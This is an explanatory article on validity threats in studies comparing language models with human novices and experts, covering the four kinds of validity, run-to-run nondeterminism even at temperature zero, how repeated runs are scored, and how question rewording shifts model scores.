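# Validity threats in studies that compare language models with human novices and experts

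## How a study compares a language model with people

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. Researchers in medicine, psychology, software engineering and other fields often compare a model's results on a task with those of human participants. The participants may be novices, who have little or no training in the task, experts, or both. The published finding is usually short, for instance that the model outperformed novices and matched experts. The research design textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines threats to validity as the specific reasons why such a finding can be partly or completely wrong.

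A model that simulates survey respondents should answer as people would, right or wrong, whereas a model that performs a task should do it well. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) treats simulating respondents as a separate type of study.

### From purpose to conclusion

*A Reference Model for Empirically Comparing LLMs with Humans* (Schneider, Fotrousi and Wohlrab, 2025) presents a general plan of these studies, based on 26 papers. The researchers kept 12 of the first 100 results from one Google Scholar search, then added 14 papers that cited at least one of the 12. Eighteen of the 26 were preprints, which are posted online without waiting for peer review. The researchers noted each study's goal, its measurements and its way of comparing them, one paper at a time, and changed the plan whenever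 a paper did not fit. They split "comparison" into separate steps for measuring the people, measuring the model and comparing the two measurements, because studies often measured people and models differently. The sample is small and grew from the top results of a single search, so the plan is more useful as a checklist than as a description of the whole literature.

The plan starts with the purpose of the comparison. Schneider and colleagues found three purposes: to show that a difficult task can be done without people, to use people as the standard of quality for a model, and to see whether a model can replace particular people. The purpose largely determines who should take part. A hospital considering giving a task to a model needs to know how its own staff perform, and would learn little from students' scores. Under the plan, researchers also decide at the design stage what result they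 expect and how they will judge the actual result, although they use those criteria only at the end.

*Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the remaining steps. The researchers looked for a substitute for expert annotators, whose work is accurate but slow and costly. The task was to sort sentences from app-store reviews by the software quality they concern, such as security or stability. The researchers tested a set of keyword-based search patterns, a crowd of paid laypeople from an online marketplace, and ChatGPT. The search patterns proved to have only limited potential.

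The people and the model both need instructions. The laypeople had a short training and had to pass a test before they could start. A model gets a prompt, which is all the text that the researcher gives it for the task: instructions, material and any worked examples. Groen and colleagues tried the laypeople's own instructions as a prompt, and also a prompt written specially for ChatGPT. (Whether identical instructions are fair to both sides is itself in dispute.)

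The model writes its reply as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, choosing each one based on those before it. A run is one answer from a model to one prompt, from a fresh start. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token; at zero, it should always pick the most likely one. *Code Roulette* (2025) warns that even then the output may still differ between runs, for technical reasons that experiments with repeated runs have examined. This variation under the same prompt and settings is called nondeterminism. Groen and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, where they could not control temperature. They tested each of two versions of ChatGPT with both prompts, with and without examples, and collected one response for each of the eight conditions.

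The study needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. For example, *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compares more than 20 models with matched human data on 11 causal judgement tasks. Stating the group is the most important part of the definition. In the study of app reviews, the baseline was a majority vote among three or six laypeople for each item, so it measures the performance of a small group, which will usually do better than one of its members working alone.

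Researchers score the model and the people against an answer key, also known as ground truth or a gold standard, which usually comes from experts. If the key is wrong on an item, a participant who got the item right loses the point. Groen and colleagues had three raters judge every item and reconciled their disagreements. Against that key, the crowd averaged 0.63 and 0.72 accuracy in two consecutive stages of the sorting by quality. The best of the eight ChatGPT conditions reached 0.66, and a majority vote of all eight reached 0.68.

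Groen and colleagues concluded that the crowd and ChatGPT did equally well. This is a fair reading of the numbers, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT had the advantage of eight conditions, while the crowd had two. When researchers pick the best of eight conditions after seeing the scores, its score is probably partly due to luck.

Schneider and colleagues tried their plan on three further papers and had trouble filling it in because the relevant decisions were often unstated. One paper timed programmers working with and without help from ChatGPT, and the average times were about 2,197 seconds with help and 2,693 without. The plan can accommodate such a study, but the study's conclusion concerns people using a tool, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT alone outperforms a programmer. Another paper compared models with human annotators on three labelling tasks. People did consistently better on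 the harder tasks, such as classifying emotions, and the models were competitive on the simpler ones, so any single verdict for the whole study would have depended on the mix of tasks.

### What "better than humans" can mean

Schneider and colleagues point out that the phrase has several statistical meanings. It may mean that the model's average score is better than people's average score, that the model beats any person every time, that it is better in most cases, or that it is never worse.

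In a hypothetical study, a tenancy lawyer, two first-year law students and a model each read five rental contracts and mark ten clauses in each as lawful or unlawful. The score is the number of clauses they mark correctly. On Contract 5, the scoring program cannot read the layout of the model's reply, so the model gets zero for that contract, however many clauses it marked correctly.

| | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 | Contract 4 | Contract 5 | Average |
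|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Student A | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Student B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Average of the three people | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Model | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

The model scores lower than the people on average, 6.4 against 7.0. However, it beats the human average on four of the five contracts. It does not outperform every person, because the lawyer beats it on every contract. All three statements are true of the same 20 scores, and an author could put any of them in an abstract.

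The human average also depends on how many lawyers and how many students the researchers recruited. If two more students took part and scored exactly as Student B did, the human average would fall to 6.2, below the model's score, even though the model's answers had not changed. The model already scores higher than the two students alone, who average 5.9. Reporting novices and experts separately removes this problem, but researchers must still decide who counts as an expert.

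The model scored zero on Contract 5 because its reply was unreadable. If the researchers ran it again and got a readable reply with five clauses right, its average would rise to 7.4 and the verdict on averages would reverse. The verdicts on whether the model wins most cases and whether it beats any person would stay the same.

Published claims tend to use the average. Koubaa and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Schneider and colleagues use as a test case, gave ChatGPT 102 problems from a programming competition. On the Python problems, ChatGPT averaged 9.06 points and people averaged 44.5. Koubaa and colleagues took this as evidence that humans are better at solving programming problems. The gap is so large that the choice of average hardly matters. It still matters who the people are, because those who enter programming competitions are not typical even of programmers. The ChatGPT versions,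 3.5 and 4, are also long out of date.

### Four kinds of validity

The usual scheme for sorting validity threats dates from 1957, when the psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 chapter by Campbell and Stanley on research about teaching, defines the two terms. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment, and external validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises. Campbell and Stanley listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell added statistical conclusion validity and construct validity. Shadish and colleagues kept these four kinds in 2002, but widened construct and external validity so that each covers the people, settings,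 treatments and measurements of a study.

Software engineers mostly know the scheme from *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, a textbook by Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues (newest edition 2024). The textbook took the four categories from Cook and Campbell, as Cruzes and ben Othmane explain in *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*. Much of the writing on validity in work with language models comes from software engineering and uses the same four categories.

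In this tradition, validity is a property of a conclusion, not of a study or a method. Shadish and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. His answers were right, but the conclusion that he could do arithmetic was false. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans was responding to subtle cues from the people around him about when to start and stop.

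*Conclusion validity* is whether the statistical analysis supports the conclusion. In the study of rental contracts, a claim that the model is worse than people is based on five contracts, three people and one run. A single unreadable reply accounts for the whole gap of 0.6 points, so the evidence for the claim is very weak.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the difference in results comes from who did the task rather than from something else that differed. If the prompt contained the full text of the tenancy statute while the students worked from memory, the model's lead might be due to the statute. The standard safeguard is random assignment, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups start out alike within known limits. But researchers cannot randomly assign a participant to be a language model, so Groen and colleagues describe their comparison as a quasi-experiment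 with nonequivalent groups. The remaining safeguard is to keep everything else as equal as possible. In Campbell and Stanley's words, "both sides of the comparison should be made with similar care and precision".

*Construct validity* concerns whether the score measures the ability that the authors name. If they call their score "knowledge of tenancy law", the model's zero on Contract 5 is a bad measurement, because it records a fault of layout. In the wider 2002 sense, construct validity also covers the labels given to people. A lawyer who works mainly on company mergers may be a poor example of an "expert" in this study, however good a lawyer she is. The term can confuse readers because it has a second use. Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that specialists in psychological testing use "construct validity" for the entire argument that a score means what its users take it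 to mean, rather than for one of four kinds of validity.

*External validity* concerns whether the finding holds for other models, people, tasks and settings. If all five contracts come from one city, the result may not hold in a country with different tenancy law. It also may not hold for the next version of the model, which may be released before the paper is published.

Improving one of the four kinds of validity can weaken another. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a more varied set of participants, which helps external validity but hurts conclusion validity. If the study of rental contracts included lawyers from ten countries, the result would apply more widely, but the lawyers' scores would vary more, making a real difference between them and the model harder to detect.

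### One fault under several headings

The definitions are reasonably clear, but authors still classify the same fault differently. The most common example is the single run, where researchers collect one answer from the model for each task and treat it as the model's performance.

Running the model only once seems like a problem of conclusion validity, because one run is a very small sample of what the model might have answered. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026), in which a model writes acceptance criteria for software, lists its single run per document under that heading. *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) also lists nondeterminism there, along with its reliance on a single version of one model, though by the definitions above that reliance looks more like a problem of external validity.

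Chance variation between runs can equally well be classed as a threat to internal validity, because it means that something other than who did the task may explain a difference in scores. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), on automatic program repair, takes this view, as does *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), on finding faults in novices' programs. The fault-finding study repeats its experiments and averages the results, whereas the repair study collects one response per task and presents this as a way to keep the comparison consistent. Collecting one response per task does treat all the models alike, but it leaves the variation between runs unmeasured.

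Groen and colleagues, who collected one response per condition, discuss nondeterminism under three of the four validity headings. They discuss it mainly under construct validity, because researchers still understand little about what they are measuring when they measure a model. They also name it as the main threat to the internal validity of their work with ChatGPT. Under conclusion validity, they could not tell whether it rules out the statistical tests that researchers normally use when the same participant appears in several conditions. Discussing it under several headings is consistent with Shadish and colleagues, who state that a single choice of method, such as the number of runs, can affect several kinds of validity.

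*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) classifies the threats to validity reported in 50 software-engineering papers, most of which used models as research tools. It allows a threat to count under more than one kind of validity. It lists dependence on a particular model under both construct and external validity, and bias in a model's judgements of other work under both internal and conclusion validity.

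Some of the disorder, however, comes from putting material under the wrong heading, a problem that predates language models. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) examined 83 articles on experiments with human participants, published in leading software-engineering journals between 2015 and 2019. Three-fifths of the passages it took from the articles' discussions of construct validity were about something else.

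## Repeated runs of the same prompt

Groen and colleagues collected one response per condition, as many researchers do. The more a model's responses to the same prompt vary, the less researchers can learn from one of them. How much they vary depends a good deal on the model, the length of its replies and the machines that run it.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Before each token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

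$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it out (*Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026, footnote). If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

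Even then, rounding can cause differences between runs that should otherwise be identical. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. Each token score comes from a very large number of such sums.

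The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He argues that the main cause is variation in the server's load, which changes the batch size. He disputes the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the post saying that the problem also occurs on processors other than graphics chips (GPUs). A researcher's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

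Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only where two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs that diverged this way. The probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities by running ten general-knowledge questions 50 times each on four models and four kinds of chip, in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. This follows from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens, a small change $d$ in the gap between their scores changes the leading token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)d$. That is $0.25d$ when the tokens are equally likely and about $0.01d$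 when one has a probability of 99%.

The movements were about the same size in all four models, and also in versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Fu and colleagues infer that if one model's results vary more than another's, it probably has more near-ties or writes longer answers. They tested only models small enough to run on a single GPU, so their conclusion is less certain for the large commercial models that most comparisons with people use.

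Longer replies can differ more between runs because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. If the reply is a single letter, a different token has no later text to affect. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so there are many more points where two tokens are almost equally likely and the choice can change from run to run. A different word early on can lead to a different method and a different result.

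Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, it was 1.71 points. The length of the reasoning model's replies to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The variation in accuracy on these problems disappeared when the researchers replaced the usual 16-bit numbers with 32-bit numbers, which have smaller rounding errors. Because they changed the hardware on purpose, the 9-point figure is a guide to how much results might vary when another laboratory repeats a study, and is probably too high for repeats on one machine.

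### A thousand runs at temperature zero

He's post also contains the best-known demonstration. He sent one prompt to a large open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval*. Chugh adds in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that the completions first diverged at token 103, where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 completions, so the other 992 must have diverged from one another later.

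He fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic. The new "batch-invariant" kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations where the order had varied. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The fix slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of mostly 25% to 45%, averaging about 34%, and attributes much of that to kernels that engineers had not yet optimised. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can accept the slowdown, but those who use a commercial service usually don't have that option. Didenko and colleagues quote documentation from the AI company Anthropic warning that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

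### Wording, answer and total score

Eighty runs of the same prompt may produce 80 different texts but far fewer different answers. A change in wording matters little if the answer stays the same, and changes in individual answers can cancel out in the total. Some experiments with repeated runs measure variation in wording, others in individual answers, and others in the total, which is why models look erratic in some experiments and steady in others.

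Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured only differences in wording. She ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models and divided the number of distinct outputs by the number of runs. At temperature zero the fraction was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which she ran on her own machine. At temperature 0.7 it was 0.99 for both. A fraction of 0.24 means about five distinct texts in 20 runs, and one of the five may account for most of the runs. A model that gave the same output all 20 times would still get 0.05. Nicholson's interpretation of the 0.24, that gpt-4o-mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time, is therefore too loose.

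The distinction between wording and answer goes back to an early systematic study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024). They ran five models, now obsolete, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. For each task, they counted the questions on which all ten replies matched word for word and those on which all ten gave the same option. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o never produced ten identical replies, yet it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of the questions. On college mathematics, it chose the same option all ten times on only 50%. Accuracy on some tasks differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst run. Agreement tended to be lower when replies were longer, as expected from the account of near-ties.

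In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) examined the consistency of individual answers separately from the total score. They asked small and medium-sized models each question on a general-knowledge test ten times, and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
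|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 59.0% | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 42.8% | 0.6 points |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 0.3 | 74% | 48.5% | 0.2 points |
| llama-3.3-70b | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |

Llama-3-8B at temperature 1 was consistent on barely a tenth of the questions, but its total score hardly changed between runs. About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so over a long test the changes nearly cancelled out. The medium-sized models were much more consistent. Consistency doesn't show that an answer is right, though. Of the questions that deepseek-llm-7b answered consistently at temperature 0.3, it got only 55% right.

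A model's score varies less between runs when the test has more questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 5,000 independent questions correctly, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The standard deviation is 5 points with 100 questions and 16 with 10. Studies with human participants tend to have few questions because people's time is expensive, so a single run is most likely to mislead in these studies.

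Several recent experiments found similar totals across repeated runs. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to turn plain-language rules, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", into test cases for a formal specification. They ran the whole job three times because GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. The three runs produced 247, 251 and 246 valid test cases out of 258. For 33 of the 43 rules, the number of valid tests was the same in every run, though the tests may have differed.

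The three runs also shared mistakes. In each, GPT-5 misread the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues" by taking "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many of the researchers' students had. Repeating a prompt shows how much a score varies by chance, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

*MemCode* (2026), on memory systems for AI agents, reports similar figures for GPT-4o-mini. Six runs at temperature zero on 1,540 questions differed by at most 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) ran GPT-5 five times in each of two settings, and the scores stayed within two points. The run used for its main results happened to be the lowest of the five on one measure, at 22.3 against an average of 23.3. This one-point difference is enough to change the ranking against a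 system that scores 23, but not against one that scores far higher.

Results are less stable on long tasks that involve writing software. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two experimental conditions were identical up to the end of the first attempt, so any difference at that stage was due to chance. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 web-development tasks passed in one condition and failed in the other. The tasks belonged to 50 projects, and the pass rate changed in 27 of them, in one case from 50% to 25%. A study of a single project might have mistaken such a change for a real effect.

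Variation between runs matters more when it is large relative to the gap that a study reports. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether a model does better on 280 science questions when its instructions describe a profession. The advantage over a plain baseline was 1.8 points in the first run, zero in the second and 0.4 in the third. The first run alone would have given a modest positive result.

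### Why temperature zero is no cure

Some randomness remains, because of hardware and batching, even when researchers try to remove it by setting the temperature to zero, and many then run the model only once. A more serious problem is that temperature zero hides how uncertain the model was. If the model gives "lawful" a 51% probability for one rental clause and 99% for another, it marks both clauses as lawful.

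Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that the practice can also make scores less precise or shift them. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and asks how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the pool. The two scores may differ because the sample contains unusually easy or hard questions, or because the model is lucky or unlucky on the questions it gets. Extra runs reduce only the second source of error.

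His example is a true/false test that the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the model's chance $x$ of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so the average score is 1/2. The variance of $x$, which comes from the choice of questions, is 1/12. The variance due to luck on a single question is $x(1-x)$, which averages $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. The total variance per question is $1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4$ with one run and $1/12 + 1/(6K)$ with $K$ runs. Four runs therefore halve it to 1/8, but no number of runs can bring it below 1/12.

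At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if $x$ is above 1/2 and always gets it wrong if $x$ is below. Scores no longer vary between runs, but each question's average score is now either 0 or 1, which raises the variance from the choice of questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is exactly as imprecise as at temperature 1, and further runs no longer help. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error stays at 5 points, whereas many runs at temperature 1 would reduce it to 2.9.

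In a second example the model is better, and $x$ is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The model's average score at temperature 1 is 2/3, or about 67%. At temperature zero it correctly answers every question with $x$ above 1/2, which is three-quarters of all the questions, so its score rises to 75% even though the model has not changed.

| Chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 | Temperature | Average score | Variance per question, one run | Variance per question, very many runs |
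|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Evenly spread from 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/27 |
| Evenly spread from 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/16 |

If human participants averaged 70% on the second test, the choice of temperature would determine whether the model or the humans scored higher. Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to know how the model performs at temperature zero, for example because a hospital will use it at that setting. In that case, 75% is the correct figure.

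The examples are simplified, and the shift may be smaller in practice. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, compared one run at temperature zero with the average of three runs at the default temperature, for five models on two language tasks. On each task, the two settings gave equivalent scores (within 5% of the scale) for four of the five models. The largest average difference was 4% of the scale. For average scores on long tests, a single run at temperature zero is therefore often a reasonable substitute for averaging several runs, though it doesn't show how much the answers would have varied.

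An average can also hide a change in behaviour. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models on the same learning task, including Centaur, a model trained to imitate human choices. At temperature zero, Centaur became much more repetitive and its scores split into two clusters. Its average remained similar to the human one, so the averages alone would have suggested that it learned much as people do.

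### The average run, the best run and the majority vote

Human participants usually answer each question once, though they might answer differently on another day. Researchers can easily run a model on the same question many times, so they have to decide which of its answers to count.

The average over runs is the closest match to a person's single attempt, because it estimates what a user who asks once can expect. Yuan and colleagues also recommend averaging several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting error bars. Ten runs of one model do not count as ten participants in the statistical analysis. The number of runs need not be large. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems, so even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence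 interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. They find that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much a model varies, and on their benchmark they consider measuring this variation a better reason to repeat runs than the gain in precision.

Researchers who report the "best of several" runs may mean the run with the highest total, which raises the score slightly through luck, or they may count a question as correct if any run got it right, which raises the score much more. When Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o on college mathematics, the median score across ten runs was 69%. The score was 88% when a question counted as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and 44% when all ten had to be right. In Miller's second example, the any-of-ten rule would raise the score from 67% to 99.8%.

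A best-of-ten score is useful where the correct answer can be picked out automatically, as when a programmer runs each candidate program against a set of tests. In most comparisons with people, the correct answer can be identified only with the answer key, which a user does not have. A fair comparison would also give the human participants ten attempts. Burkert and colleagues report the worst of three runs alongside the average, which is more informative for a user who cannot check the reply.

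A user could take a majority vote in practice, because it does not require the answer key. Voting helps on questions where the model is right more often than wrong, and hurts on the others. If the model has a 40% chance of answering a true/false question correctly, a vote over many runs will almost always be wrong. In Miller's second example, a vote over very many runs would score 75%, the same as temperature zero, because both methods select the more likely answer. Votes over a few runs still vary. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) pooled five answers to each of 181 hard questions and repeated the whole procedure five times. The pooled score of one model, GPT-OSS, ranged from 19% to 27%.

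The natural human counterpart of a majority vote over a model's runs is a majority vote among people. Groen and colleagues' crowd score was such a vote, so a vote over several ChatGPT runs would have been a fair match for it. To compare ChatGPT's average run with people, they would have needed the average score of the laypeople working alone.

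## Experiments that change the wording of the task

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when the wording or format of a task changes but the task does not. Repeated runs of one prompt show how much the answers vary under that wording, but not how much they would change under another. Many studies that compare a model with people use a single wording. If an equally good wording would have moved the model from just above the human baseline to just below it, the study's conclusion depends on a choice that few readers will notice.

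### Misspelt, padded and paraphrased questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial and six open-weight models for prompt sensitivity. The researchers, most of them at Meta, took six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU (many school and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They changed the questions in 15 ways, sorted into four groups, and compared each model's accuracy on the changed and original questions. The table gives the largest drop in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

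| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing short words, two kinds of extra spaces, merged words, split words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | Different words, different sentence structure, or free rewording | 0.38 | 5.66 |
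| Average of the four groups | | 2.58 | 5.13 |

These drops are informative only if a changed question still has the same answer. Romanou and colleagues counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to find it. For the four riskiest changes (typos, missing words, merged words and split words), GPT-5 judged 2,400 changed questions and rejected five. Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. In the failures, the change affected a crucial word. Deleting "of" or "to", for example, can make it unclear how two quantities are related.

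This check shows that the questions were still answerable, but they may have become harder to read. The typo program selects each word for misspelling with 50% probability. Human participants would probably lose some points on such text too, though Romanou and colleagues did not test any people. A study that gave a model misspelt questions and people clean ones would therefore be unfair to the model.

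The averages of 2.58 and 5.13 points somewhat overstate the typical drop, because they include only the worst change in each group. Averaged over all 15 changes, the drop is about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for GPT-5. Padding with spaces and padding with line breaks each raised Claude's score by a point or more. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. The results also depend heavily on the test. Resampling the six tests gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points for GPT-5's 5.66-point drop on paraphrases.

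Some open-weight models lost far more. Padding the prompt with quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points, the source of the "up to 21%" in the paper's abstract, and Qwen-32B's by 4.6 points.

Across all pairings of one change with one test, a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models 63% of the time. This figure excludes the two commercial models, and it makes the effect seem larger than it is because it counts any swap, even between models with almost equal scores. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rank correlation between the original and new order averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so a typical change had the effect of roughly one to three such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks altered the order much more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

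Whether a change preserves the task also depends on what the model has to produce. On HumanEval, a test in which models complete short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs could not run even where the logic was right. A human programmer would presumably have corrected the word automatically. This difference between the model and the programmer is real, but reporting it as a difference in programming ability would be a mistake.

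### Splitting the variation between questions and wordings

Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much from the wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be the wording. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

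The first part is the variance, across questions, in the share of wordings under which the model answers correctly. The second part is the variance across wordings within each question, averaged over all questions.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Share right | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
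| Question B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

The two shares average 0.6 and each differs from that average by 0.4, so the item variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The prompt variance is the average of 0 and 0.16, which is 0.08. They add up to 0.24, the total variance of ten answers of which six are right ($0.6 \times 0.4$). Romanou and colleagues call the prompt variance divided by the total variance the brittleness score, which here is 0.08/0.24, or one third.

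The brittleness score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It is easy to misread because it depends on the questions as well as the model. If the example had a third question that the model always got wrong, the item variance would rise to 0.187, the prompt variance would fall to 0.053, and the brittleness score would drop from 33% to 22%, although the model's answers to Question B would be no more consistent. The score also depends on the choice of changes, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of changes would raise every model's score.

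The prompt part may also include variation from nondeterminism, because the researchers ran each model only once on each version of each question. In the example, the model might have a 20% chance of getting Question B right whatever the wording, in which case its one success under Wording 1 would be luck. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their prompt variance as an upper limit. With several runs per wording, they could have measured the variation between runs separately, as a third part.

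*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, separated the effect of wording from the variation between runs with the same wording. It ran its original scoring prompts a second time on the same 30 papers, then tried paraphrased prompts and prompts without examples. Only one change of rank involved a pair that the original prompts had clearly separated. Human reviewers and an AI system called Reviewer2 swapped places on one measure under the paraphrased prompts. Neither the human reviewers nor Reviewer2 saw these prompts, which were used only to score their reviews.

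Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a language model which of two described business models was more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint. They used five phrasings meant to be equivalent, repeated each 20 times, and measured the probability the model gave to each answer. Restructuring the question's clauses shifted this probability by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings. Turning verbs into nouns shifted it by 16.5 points from the original. Replacing words with synonyms shifted it by only 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

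In a separate test, the researchers asked which business model was "better written" instead of which was more likely to succeed, and the answer moved by about 13 points. A supposedly neutral paraphrase could therefore move the result more than a different question did. But the whole experiment used one pair of descriptions, and the question has no known right answer. Even a larger shift in probability, such as a fall from 90% to 70%, would leave the more likely answer unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that wording has an effect beyond chance, but we can't infer much from it about the size of that effect across a whole test.

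### Rigid scoring as an explanation

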